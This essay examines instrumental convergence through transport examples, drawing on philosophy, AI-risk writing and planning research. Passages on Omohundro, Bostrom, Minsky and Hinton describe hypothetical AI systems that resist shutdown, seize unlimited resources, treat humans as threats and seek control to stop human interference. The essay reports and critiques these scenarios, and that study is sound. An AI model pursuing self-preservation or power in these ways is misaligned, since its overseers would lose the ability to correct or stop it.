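# Why Different Aims Share the Same Subgoals: The Example of Owning Transport

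## What does it mean to say that owning transport is a subgoal of many aims?

Five people in the same town have different aims. One commutes to a job across the river, another visits a parent in the next county, a third delivers bread before dawn, a fourth goes to concerts, and the last needs regular treatment at a hospital forty minutes away. A car would help all five. A stranger who didn't know their aims could still guess that getting a car might be part of their plans.

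Philosophers and AI researchers call the general version of that guess instrumental convergence. It is the idea that agents with very different aims tend to pursue the same means. An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, which includes people, companies and some software. AI alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, are interested in the idea because they may face a capable system whose goals nobody knows. If the idea holds, they can still predict part of that system's behaviour.

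Even in a seemingly easy case like the car, "owning transport is a subgoal of many aims" can mean several things, some nearly trivial and some seriously disputed. Distinguishing them takes a few definitions.

### Goals, subgoals and plans

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A subgoal, often called an instrumental goal in the literature, is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, illustrates the difference with a donation to charity. The donor wants poor people to live better, and would stop giving after learning that the money didn't help them.

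Arbital's *Instrumental*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of someone who wants to drink milk. She has to drive to the store, which requires being inside her car, which requires opening the car door. Being inside the car and opening the door are both subgoals. A plan arranges such steps in the order they happen, as a sequence of actions that an agent expects to lead from the present situation to the goal.

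People drop a subgoal when it no longer serves their aim. In Read the Sequences' *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants chocolate and is about to drive to a supermarket a mile south to buy some. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the store's stock. The person still wants chocolate but no longer has a use for the car, so they phone for a chocolate pizza instead.

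Yudkowsky also explains why planners use subgoals. If being in the car reliably gets you to the shop, however you got in, then you can work out the drive and how to get in separately. The subgoal is no use when that regularity fails. For example, people don't get into a car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, because the wrecked car could no longer take them anywhere.

By these definitions, some of the five aims are not terminal. People go to work mostly for the wages and to hospital for their health. The example still works, because a subgoal only has to serve some other goal, terminal or not. But the baker wants a car to deliver bread, delivers bread for the money, and may want the money partly to keep the car running. Counting each of these as a separate aim that the car serves would inflate the total. LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental* warns more generally that adding up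 instrumental values across a web of causes and effects gives no meaningful sum, because you may count some of the value twice.

### Needing a car, being helped by one, and owning one

The milk example uses the word "need" loosely. A means is necessary if no available plan reaches the goal without it, and merely helpful if it makes success more likely or easier. Opening the door is close to necessary for getting into the car, but the car isn't necessary for getting milk, because the milk drinker could walk or ask a neighbour. Most of the five townspeople also have alternatives, such as buses, trains, lifts from friends and hospital transport. Only the baker, who carries trays of loaves at four in the morning, has almost none.

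So the claim must be that a car helps, which depends on what you compare it with. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a flight to San Francisco. If you want to go, buying a $20,000 ticket is better than staying at home, but it is a poor plan when another seller charges $400. To show that a means is a subgoal of most aims, you have to show that no alternative serves them better, which is much harder than showing that it is better than doing nothing. Broad means pass this test more easily than narrow ones. It is hard to think of a plan that beats "acquire resources" without acquiring any, but easy to think of one that beats digging them up with a pickaxe. Owning a car is one of the narrower means, so a better alternative is easier to find.

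Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit. On the probabilistic account, which is the natural one for transport, a car promotes the visit to the parent if the visit is more likely with the car than without it. But "without it" could mean staying at home or taking the train, and the car's contribution is very different in the two cases.

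The example supports the claim that access to transport, meaning being able to use it when you need it, helps with many aims. Getting from access to ownership, meaning holding it permanently, requires further facts about prices, frequency of use and alternatives. None of the five people's aims includes owning a vehicle, and Arbital's chain from milk to car door would work just as well with a borrowed car. The concert-goer might want a car on ten evenings a year. The baker wants one every morning, so owning may well be the sensible way for her to secure access, depending on the cost.

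### One person's many aims and many agents' single aims

Suppose one woman has all five aims. She works across the river, has a parent who lives far away, sells bread at weekends, likes concerts and goes to the hospital every month. The five townspeople had the same aims between them, but her decision can differ from theirs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car costs 3,000 a year and is worth 1,000 a year more than the best alternative for each aim. The woman would get 5,000 of benefit for 3,000, so she buys the car. Each of the townspeople would pay 3,000 for 1,000 of benefit, so none of them buys one.

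Everyday talk about useful means mostly concerns people with many aims. AISafety.info observes that people who want different things often converge on making money or going to college. That seems right, but each of those people has dozens of aims, and money attracts them partly because it serves so many at once. An agent with only one of those aims wouldn't necessarily make the same choice.

Claims about an AI's subgoals have to hold for agents with different goals, because the theorist doesn't know which goal a given system will end up with. Arbital illustrates this with four imaginary superintelligences. One wants paperclips, one wants diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing civilisation spread across the galaxies. Their best plans would differ in detail, but Arbital suggests that all of them would include some way to "transport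 matter and energy efficiently".

A driving example comes closer to this form than the one about college. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web companion to a book on superintelligence, notes that drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point. Even if each driver has only one destination, nearly all of them need the same means. But the example includes only people who are already driving. The five townspeople are a similar sample, since they all want to be somewhere else. A car would be of almost no use to a sixth who wanted to finish a novel at her kitchen table.

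The townspeople are also alike in ways that the example does not emphasize. They tire when they walk, use the same roads and buy from the same shops. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns that all human minds form a tight cluster within the space of possible minds, so that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill count as very similar. If people with different aims share a subgoal, that is therefore only weak evidence that agents very unlike humans would share it too.

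Having many aims can also hold an agent back. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. The woman with five aims also has rent to pay and may dislike traffic. An agent with one aim has no other goals to protect, so it might go further to get a means that helps, or it might not seek general means at all. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. An argument from human errands to AI systems therefore can't assume that having a single aim strengthens or weakens an agent's reason to seek a shared means.

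### Bostrom's definition and the claims inside it

Most of the debate starts from Bostrom's 2012 definition. He calls a means convergent if getting it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and if this holds across many different final goals (his term for terminal goals) and many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He doesn't list cars, though a car is a kind of resource. His one everyday example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of aims do it because failing to file causes trouble that would interfere with those aims.

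That definition contains an inference from one claim to another, and the first can be true when the second is false. The usefulness claim is that having some means X would raise the chance of success for most goals. The pursuit claim is that most agents will try to get X. Thorstad calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and stresses that the first is about goals while the second is about what agents will do. Gallow draws nearly the same distinction, between what would be valuable for an agent to have and what would be rational for the agent to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take and would quite possibly fail. Similarly, a student might gladly accept a car as a gift but never save up for one. The usefulness claim is true for her, but it would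 be wrong to predict that she will try to get a car.

According to Bostrom, even when agents do pursue a convergent means, an observer can predict only that they will pursue it, not which particular actions they will take. In the town, an observer could predict that the five will arrange some way of getting around, but not that each will buy a car.

Neither claim covers every goal or every agent. A man who aims to live without cars is not a counterexample, just as, in Arbital, an agent that wants to make paperclips without superconductors doesn't refute the claim that superconductors are useful for most goals. But writers set very different thresholds for "most". Arbital suggests that at least 90 per cent of a large set of simple goals should favour the means, though it acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires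 only that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals be more likely than not to pursue the thing. Gallow uses a still weaker test, which counts an option as convergent if such an agent is more likely to choose it than chance would predict. With five options, that means a probability of more than one in five. Suppose that the townspeople can drive, cycle, walk, take the bus or stay at home, and that 30 per cent of agents with random goals would drive. Driving then passes Gallow's test and fails the other two, so two people who agree on the figure could still disagree about whether transport is a convergent subgoal.

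The structure claim is that different aims share subgoals because of how goal-directed planning works, whatever the goal. Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument about a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources "because of the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", even though no one had programmed it to.

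The car example doesn't fit that claim well. A car is useful to the five because of facts about where they live: the office, the parent, the customers, the concert hall and the hospital are all some distance away, and there are roads to them. In Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky also ties subgoals to the world, allowing them only where causes and effects are regular enough for a planner to rely on. One respondent in the forum thread *Exercise* goes further, arguing that you can build toy universes in which the steps towards any two goals have nothing in common, though the respondent finds it hard to imagine the real world ever being like that. If such universes are possible, planning alone can't guarantee shared subgoals. A weaker version of the structure claim would still hold, in which any competent planner looks for useful means and the layout of the world determines how often different planners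 find the same ones.

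## Who has argued from everyday means such as money and travel, and to what conclusion?

Long before computers existed, philosophers noticed that people with different aims want some of the same things. Their usual example was money rather than transport. They mostly agreed about the observation but drew very different conclusions from it, some of which are hard to reconcile with the one AI theorists draw.

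### Money and power

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle looked for the highest good, which people want for its own sake and for which they want everything else. He briefly ruled out wealth because, he wrote, it is merely useful and people want it for the sake of something else. He therefore rejected money as a life's aim because of the same usefulness that makes it attractive to everyone.

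In the *Politics*, he also argued that wealth is a collection of tools for running a household or a city, and that no craft needs an unlimited supply of tools. A carpenter with enough saws has no use for another. Aristotle thought people who pile up money without end were making a mistake. In his view, they care about living rather than living well, and because that desire has no limit, they want unlimited means to satisfy it. If he is right, a shared subgoal such as wealth is normally worth pursuing only as far as the aim it serves requires.

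Thomas Hobbes denied that there is a highest good or a point at which people stop seeking more. In *Leviathan* (1651) he defined a person's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". The definition doesn't specify the good, so riches, reputation and friends all count as power, whatever their owner wants them for. He claimed that all people have a restless desire for more power, which ends only in death. Someone content with a moderate amount still has to seek more, he argued, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

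Hobbes concluded that people need a common authority strong enough to keep the peace, because without one their competition for power leads to war. The argument depends much more on people's neighbours than on their goals, since without rivals and insecurity they would lose most of their reason to accumulate power endlessly.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1900), in *The Philosophy of Money*, called money the purest example of a tool. Most tools suit only a few jobs, but money can serve any purpose that buying something can serve, because it has no job of its own. Simmel inferred that a sum of money is worth more than any single thing it could buy, because its owner can also choose among all the other things. A person who doesn't yet know what she will need therefore has good reason to prefer cash to a car.

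But Simmel was more interested in what happens to people who spend their lives collecting money. They start to value it for itself, as a miser does, and lose sight of the purposes it was meant to serve. He saw this as a general feature of modern life. It also complicates any argument from human behaviour, because money may be a subgoal for the person pursuing it or may have become a terminal goal, and an observer can't easily tell which from the behaviour alone.

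### Rawls's primary goods

John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on means that serve many different aims. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, talents or religion. They also don't know what they want from life, so it is hard to see how they could choose anything.

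Rawls's solution was a list of things he presumed a rational person wants whatever else they want, which he called primary goods. The social ones are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. People behind the veil of ignorance can assume that they will be better off with more of these, and choose accordingly. Someone reasoning about an AI system with unknown goals is in a similar position, except that the goals are the system's and not their own.

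Rawls also uses the list to identify the worst-off group, which he defines by its share of primary goods rather than by its happiness. He allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit this group, so his theory depends heavily on whether the goods on the list serve everyone's aims.

Rawls saw that some people might turn out not to want much wealth, perhaps for religious reasons. He answered that they would lose nothing by having a claim to it, since nobody would force them to take it.

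Adina Schwartz (1973), in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, objected that preferring more wealth to less already favors some ideas of the good life over others. She described a socialist for whom wealth beyond a modest amount would get in the way of living well. Thomas Nagel (1973), in *Rawls on Justice*, granted that primary goods help with many different plans of life, but pointed out that they help with some much more than others. They are most useful to people who want to follow their own path without interference, and much less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one with particular economic relations or one whose members work together to develop certain human capacities.

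Nagel's point also explains why it isn't enough to reply that you can always refuse your share. If everyone in town gets more money, the man who aims to live without cars can turn his down, but he will still have to live among everyone else's cars. His aim concerns what the whole town does, so a bigger share for each person may set it back.

Much of the usefulness claim survives the objection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra 3,000 a year raises one woman's chance of living as she wants from 20 to 80 per cent, and another's from 50 to 51. The money is useful to both, so it would count as a convergent means under a definition that requires only that the chance go up. It would still be odd to call it neutral between them. The example of the man who wants a car-free town also shows that a means can help most people when each gets it alone but hurt some of them when everyone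 gets it.

Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). He accepted that primary goods don't serve every conception of the good equally well, but denied that justice requires this. Justice has to be fair to persons, and it can be without giving every way of life the same chance of flourishing. He also thought the critics had read too much into "wealth", by which he meant control over exchangeable means of meeting human needs. Even a religious community that shares everything needs some wealth in this sense, and needing it is different from wanting to be rich.

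Rawls later changed the basis for his list of primary goods. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he admitted that the original text was ambiguous about whether the list rested on human psychology alone or also on a moral idea of the person, and he chose the moral idea.

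That is probably a good defence of his theory of justice, but it gives up the part that most resembles instrumental convergence. The original claim sounded like a prediction about what anyone would want, whereas the revised one is about what citizens can fairly claim. It wouldn't help anyone predict what a stranger, let alone a machine, will pursue.

### Sen's bicycle

Schwartz and Nagel worried that the same goods serve some aims better than others, whereas the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worried that they serve some people better than others, even when those people have the same aims. In *Equality of What?* (1980), he argued that Rawls should have been concerned with what goods do for people rather than with the goods themselves.

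Sen's best-known illustration is a means of transport. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), he breaks down the value of a bicycle into a sequence. The bicycle is a commodity with the characteristic of providing transport. That characteristic gives its owner the capability to move about in a way she otherwise might not be able to. Moving about may then give her pleasure, if she wants to go somewhere or enjoys the ride.

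Any step in the sequence can fail. Someone whose legs are paralysed may own the same bicycle as her neighbour and be no more mobile than before. If we counted bicycles, or the money to buy them, we would judge the two women equal. Sen thought we should judge justice by capability instead, meaning what each of them is actually able to do.

Rawls answered Sen in *Political Liberalism* that his theory started from citizens whose capacities fall within the normal range, and that a legislature could deal with illness and disability once it knew how common they were and what treatment would cost. He also thought that a society needs a measure it can apply in public with the information it has. Someone's income is much easier to find out than everything she can do with it. Sen had argued in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that ordinary differences such as age and pregnancy, and not only unusual cases,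 affect how much people can do with the same income.

Rawls has a point about measurement, but Sen's point matters more for the transport example. Whether a resource is useful depends on the agent who holds it as well as on the agent's goal. Saying that a car would help all five people means assuming that they can drive, can afford fuel and have roads to where they want to go.

### From a mathematical proof to the stars

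The AI argument also starts from means that serve many ends, but the people who make it worry about how far an agent might go to get them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early version. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion in the 2010 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

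Finding a proof is a good choice of goal because it has nothing to do with land, money or power. But looking for one takes computation, which requires machines and energy. More machines would allow a wider search and make success more likely. The goal doesn't limit how much effort to spend or whose machines to use. So a sufficiently capable program whose only goal was the proof would have a reason to turn whatever it could reach into supercomputers.

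Each step is plausible, though the last depends heavily on further assumptions. If the program could find the proof in an afternoon on one computer, taking over the Earth would be much slower. The last step makes sense only if the problem is hard enough, or the program uncertain enough, that extra machines are still worth the effort of getting them.

Omohundro's 2008 paper turned the example into a general argument. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and an agent with more of these can achieve almost any goal better. A system that tries to maximise its expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are, will therefore be under pressure to acquire these resources and use them efficiently, whether by exploring and trading or by stealing and killing. Omohundro worried that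 such a system would disregard harm to others unless someone had built that concern into its goals. He wanted designers to be careful about goals, and he also suggested a "universal constitution" with institutions to protect individual rights. He didn't conclude that disaster was unavoidable.

Bostrom begins his discussion of resources with people, who acquire far more than they need to survive, partly for comfort and largely for social reasons such as status, mates and influence. He calls it entirely unwarranted to infer from this that a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop at a modest level of resources, perhaps enough computers to run its own mind.

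His first reason is that, with mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into things that serve almost any goal, such as more computers, backup systems or defences. His second is that expanding into space could take few resources. An agent that could build a self-reproducing space probe would need only one successful launch, after which the probes would copy themselves and spread, so even a tiny benefit could justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet, for example, could use material from elsewhere to protect the planet or to work out better ways of running it.

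Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, though each check would add less than the one before. Bostrom notes that the agent has a reason to continue only as long as checking has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility.

He also considers an agent that cares less about the future. Suppose it values anything that happens *t* years from now at a fraction δ^t of its present value, with δ between 0 and 1. A probe launched in year *t* then brings a benefit of δ^t·B at a cost of δ^t·C, so its net value is δ^t(B − C). This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows but stays positive whenever B is greater than C, so later expansion matters less to the agent but is still worthwhile.

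Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence without serious rivals could have any of an extremely wide range of final goals and still have a reason to acquire resources without limit. If its only aim were to calculate the digits of pi, it would in many situations also have a reason to eliminate potential threats. He notes that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources.

Bostrom allows that acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to get them easily or put them to use. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. An agent that starts late, for example, might find that rivals have already taken everything within reach. And if a superintelligence can't be sure whether others like it exist, its reasons for acquiring resources depend on strategic considerations that Bostrom says nobody fully understands.

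These exceptions fit the townspeople fairly well. They have no cheap way of multiplying their possessions, a second car would cost about as much as the first, and other people already own most of what they might want. So by Bostrom's own account, the town is a poor model for the case he fears. The car example can support his claim that resources are widely useful, but his case for unlimited acquisition depends on his assumptions about technology and the absence of rivals. Hobbes thought almost the opposite about rivals, that they were the reason people could never stop acquiring more. The two views are compatible because competition can make resources both more urgent to get and harder to get. But this means you can't predict how much an agent will try to acquire just by knowing its goal.

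### The airport and the petrol station

AI researchers often use travel to explain shared subgoals to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, favours the example of getting to an airport. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, WNYC Studios' transcript of a 2023 radio interview, the journalist Joshua Rothman asks him where an AI's dangerous goals would come from. Hinton answers that bad actors might supply them, but that they could also arise because an effective system needs to be able to create its own subgoals. If you want to get back to the US, you have to get to an airport, so getting to an airport becomes a subgoal. He then says that a very general subgoal, to "get more control", helps with almost all goals, and that AI systems will quickly realise this. He goes on to discuss systems that decide to stop humans interfering.

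Hinton has told the story several times with different journeys. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of a conference session, he describes a trip from Switzerland to North America and names more power as the general subgoal, which would be helpful "other things being equal". In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), the traveller starts in Britain, and Hinton uses the airport to make the more modest point that a system given one purpose can derive others from it.

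The airport example supports the modest point that planners create subgoals well, but it gives much less support to the claim about control. People need an airport only for certain trips, not for baking bread or proving theorems, so the example doesn't show that planners with different goals create the same subgoal. Hinton reaches the general claim by switching examples halfway through, from the airport, which almost no goal requires, to control, which he says helps with nearly all goals.

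The traveller's interest in the airport also ends once she reaches the gate, whereas there is no obvious point at which an agent has enough control. She doesn't need to run the airport either, and trying to take over the control tower wouldn't help her catch a flight, because other people would stop her. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for these limits, and for a traveller other things are never equal. Hinton presumably expects that they might be for a system much smarter than its overseers, but the analogy gives no reason to think so.

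Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, rejects the conclusion for a different reason. In Rothman's magazine profile of Hinton, which Scanlan annotated for a journalism website, LeCun says that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. Hinton's claim, however, is that AI systems would want control as a means, as the traveller wants to get to the airport, and that doesn't require a desire to dominate. LeCun also says that it will be relatively easy to give AI systems objectives that align with ours, which is a more relevant objection. Hinton thinks nobody knows how to do that. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that by August 2025 Hinton was proposing that companies try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. A mother is more capable than her baby, but she cares about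 it and the baby largely controls her.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI alignment, offer the analogy of drivers who nearly all have to stop for fuel. It is better than the airport example in one respect, because the drivers need the same thing even though they have different destinations.

The petrol station analogy still falls well short of showing that a driver would seek control of the station. She drives past when her tank is full, and when she needs petrol she pays for it and leaves the station open for the next customer. She would behave differently if she doubted that the pumps would be working tomorrow. Then she might fill a few cans as well as the tank, and if she were worried enough and strong enough, she might try to seize the station. That is Hobbes's argument again, and it depends on how secure the supply is and who else wants it, neither of which the analogy mentions.

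## Why do plans for different aims share steps?

Drivers with different destinations stop at the same petrol stations because cars run on fuel and few other places sell it. This explanation seems to have little to do with how the drivers plan. According to the structure claim, however, shared subgoals come from planning itself. To test that claim, we need to look at how a planner builds a plan and where two plans begin to overlap.

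### Means-ends analysis

In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early program that planned by setting up subgoals. They built it to imitate how college students solved logic problems while thinking aloud.

GPS works with objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a chess position or a formula, and an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The program compares its current object with the goal object and picks out the most important difference. It then looks up an operator that affects that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets up the new problem of changing the situation so that it can, and works on that problem in the same way.

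Newell and colleagues illustrate means-ends analysis with a car. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and his car changes distance. But the car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. That is a difficulty of communication, which a telephone removes.

Each step replaces a hard difference with an easier one. The father can't do much about several miles of road, but he can do something about a battery, and making a phone call is easier still.

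The steps after the first don't depend on the school. If he had wanted to take his son to the dentist, he would still have needed the car, the battery and the phone. GPS has a table that lists the operators that affect each kind of difference. When two goals differ from the present situation in the same way, GPS looks up the same row and finds the same operators, so the plans share steps.

The father already owns the car, though, and only needs it to run. A borrowed car would have worked just as well, as with the drive for milk.

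GPS also abandons subgoals that look too hard. In one logic problem, it had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", which included replacing an "if" with an "or". The first rule it tried would have required removing another difference that was no easier to remove, so it dropped that subgoal and found a rule that worked. Similarly, the father might give up on getting the battery and call a taxi. A plan can leave out a relevant means because getting it is harder than reaching the goal some other way.

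Newell and colleagues called GPS general because it kept its problem-solving methods separate from the subject matter. Someone had to supply the objects, operators and differences for each new subject, but the methods stayed the same. Given these definitions for trigonometry, GPS could also try to prove identities, one of which took 33 goals and subgoals. The operators were new, but the list of differences was almost the same as in logic, because both subjects involve rearranging expressions.

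Separating the planner from the subject helps test the structure claim. If the same planner sets different subgoals in different subjects, the subjects must account for the difference. The overlap between GPS's subgoals in logic and trigonometry fits this explanation, since the two subjects are similar. Getting a car was not a useful subgoal in either.

Goal-directed programs don't have to plan by subgoals. Newell and colleagues noted that none of the chess or checkers programs of their day made essential use of the method. A chess program that only searches through possible moves might still protect its queen, because losing the queen tends to lead to defeat. Protecting the queen would then be a shared step in its play, even though the program has no subgoals.

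### Chaining backwards from three destinations

A small planning problem shows the overlap more exactly. Suppose a woman can walk from her home to a car dealer and to a café where she can work. Her parent's house, the hospital and the concert hall are each twenty miles away, in different directions. She has no money and no car, and she can take four kinds of action.

| Action | What must be true first | What it makes true | What it makes false |
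|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | She is within walking distance of the next place | She is at the next place | She is at the old place |
| Earn money | She is at the café | She has money | Nothing |
| Buy a car | She is at the dealer and has money | She has a car | She has money |
| Drive | She has a car | She is at the next place | She is at the old place |

To keep things simple, the car is always wherever she is and fuel is free.

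Suppose her goal is to be at her parent's house. She can get there only by driving, so having a car becomes a subgoal. She can get a car only by buying one, so she has to be at the dealer with money. She can get money only by working, so she has to be at the café, which she can walk to from home. Her plan is then to walk to the café, earn money, walk to the dealer, buy a car and drive to her parent's house.

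If the goal is the hospital or the concert hall, only the last of the five steps changes. The first four are identical in all three plans, whether one woman has all three aims or three women in her position have one each.

The plans overlap this much because only one kind of action meets each requirement, whether that is covering twenty miles or getting a car. The destinations also have to be far away. If she only wanted to be at the café, she would plan a short walk.

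### Landmarks

Planning researchers call a fact in such a chain a landmark if it is unavoidable. Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann, in *On the Extraction, Ordering, and Usage of Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves a given problem.

They describe an action *a* by three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). If *s* is the set of facts that are true now and includes pre(*a*), then taking the action produces the new set

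(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*).

A planning problem consists of the available actions, a set *I* of facts true at the start, and a set *G* of goal facts. A fact *L* is a landmark if it is true at some point, counting the start and the end, in every sequence of actions that leads from *I* to *G*.

In the woman's problem, having a car, having money, being at the café and being at the dealer are landmarks for all three destinations.

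The method of Porteous and colleagues for finding landmarks is close to what we just did by hand. It works backwards from the goal, collects the actions that could achieve each fact and looks for preconditions those actions share. Some of the candidates it produces are wrong. In one of their examples, a traveller can get from A to D either through E or through B and C. The method first picks out E as a candidate because that route is shorter, but E isn't a landmark, because the longer route avoids it.

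To catch such mistakes, they remove every action that could make the candidate true and check whether the goal can still be reached. They also pretend that actions never make anything false. This can only make the problem easier, so if the goal still can't be reached, the candidate must be a landmark. If the woman can't buy a car, she can still earn money and walk around town, but she will never get to the hospital.

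The check is quick but can miss some landmarks. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) proves that deciding exactly whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it about as hard as planning itself. The paper also explains that a fact is typically a landmark because it is a shared precondition for reaching some other landmark. Money is a landmark here because she can't buy a car without it.

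The definition also counts any fact that is true at the start as a landmark, so some landmarks are not things an agent would try to get. Being at home is a landmark for all three of the woman's goals because she starts there. If you counted shared landmarks to measure convergence, you would have to leave such facts out.

### Adding a bus

Suppose that a bus runs from outside the woman's home to all three destinations and that she needs money for the fare. She can walk to the café, earn some money, walk home and take the bus. Adding this one action means that having a car and being at the dealer are no longer landmarks for any of her goals, even though she and her goals haven't changed.

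Having money is still a landmark, because both the car and the bus require it. Porteous and colleagues give a similar example in which either of two planes can carry a package from Los Angeles to Boston. The package has to be at Los Angeles airport, where both planes load, but it doesn't have to be in a particular plane.

Karpas and Richter (2017), in *Landmarks*, define a landmark as a formula that must be true at some point in every plan. If we allow formulas that join facts with "or", then "she has a car or is on a bus" is also a landmark. Every plan still has this in common, but you can no longer tell from it what she will buy.

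A commuter who could get to work without a car may well buy one anyway. In the cost-sensitive planning that Karpas and Richter describe, each action has a cost, and a planner can look for the plan with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car costs 3,000 a year plus 5 per return trip, while the bus costs 20 per return trip in fares and lost time. Going to ten concerts a year would cost 200 by bus and 3,050 by car. Commuting on 230 days would cost 4,600 by bus and 4,150 by car, so the commuter's lowest-cost plan includes a car.

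Landmarks therefore capture the strict sense of needing a means, while the convergence argument requires only the looser sense, in which the means helps more than the alternatives do. A subgoal could appear in the best plans for nearly every goal without being a landmark for any of them. Applying the looser sense requires knowing the prices, because a change such as a doubled bus fare would put a car in more people's best plans.

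### What a planner gains from landmarks

Landmarks can also make planning faster, which is a reason to use them as subgoals. Hoffmann and colleagues broke problems into pieces by giving an ordinary planner landmarks as intermediate goals. They tested this in eight domains (families of problems that involve the same kinds of action). The method consistently sped up two versions of one planner, sometimes dramatically, and sped up another planner in about half of the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer.

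A planner with limited time may head for a landmark even if a longer search would have found a slightly better route. This saves time only if the domain has landmarks, which depends on the actions available in it. Whether people, or agents that learn to play games, choose waypoints this way is an experimental question.

*The LAMA Planner* (2014) applied landmarks to planning with costs, which is closer to the commuter's situation. It credits Porteous and colleagues (2001) with introducing landmarks.

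This research does not directly address instrumental convergence, because a landmark belongs to one problem and convergence is about what many problems have in common. In *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation*, Pérez-Corral, Garrido and Sebastia (2025) call this dependence on particular tasks the main limitation of classical methods for extracting landmarks. Their alternative learns from many tasks in the same domain which landmarks tend to go together, and weights those relationships.

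The stranger in the first example did roughly this when he guessed that the townspeople might want cars. He had seen many errands in similar towns and knew what they tended to require. His guess, like the learned weights, would be much less useful in a place where people had different actions available to them.

### A button for every goal

An extreme case would be a room with a thousand buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. One makes a diamond appear, another cures a disease and another proves a theorem. Pressing a button has no preconditions and no other effects.

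Given any of the thousand goals in this room, the same backward-chaining planner searches for an action that achieves the goal, finds one button, and presses it because the button has no preconditions. The only landmarks are the goal itself and the facts that were true at the start. Plans for different goals therefore share no subgoals, even though this is the same planner that recommended buying a car.

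This world arguably requires hardly any planning. If each button were instead behind ten locked doors of its own, and each door had its own key hidden in a different place, every plan would be long and have many subgoals. Two different goals would still share no physical means, because each key opens only one door. But if a single outer door stood in front of everything, its key would become a landmark for all thousand goals.

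Goal-directed planning produces shared subgoals only if some actions or resources serve many goals, and if those goals don't all have easier routes of their own. The forum respondent who thought one could build toy universes without shared steps was right, and such universes are easy to build.

When there are fewer possible first moves than goals, some plans must share a first move. With 300 goals and 3 possible first moves, at least one move must begin the plans for 100 or more goals, however the planner chooses its plans. In general, with *n* goals and *b* possible first moves, some move begins the plans for at least *n*/*b* goals. In the button room, *b* equals *n*, so this guarantees only that some button begins the plan for at least one goal. Even with 3 moves, it guarantees a shared first move for only a third of the goals, and that move could be as trivial as opening the front door.

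Staying in operation is a better candidate for a subgoal that comes from planning itself. An agent that has been switched off can't press any button. If it can press its button immediately, it has nothing to protect. But if the buttons are at the end of a long corridor and someone may cut the agent's power on the way, keeping the power on helps with almost every goal. Staying in operation is more generally useful than owning a car, because every action requires an agent and only some require a vehicle. Its usefulness still depends on the world, though, because there has to be a threat that the agent can do something about.

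The real world is much more like the town than the button room. Most things people want take energy, materials, time or other people's cooperation, and one source of these can serve many purposes. Even technology that seems to give us a button for everything tends to create new shared requirements. Someone who can order groceries, medicine and a taxi on her phone has less use for a car, but all three orders require a phone and money.

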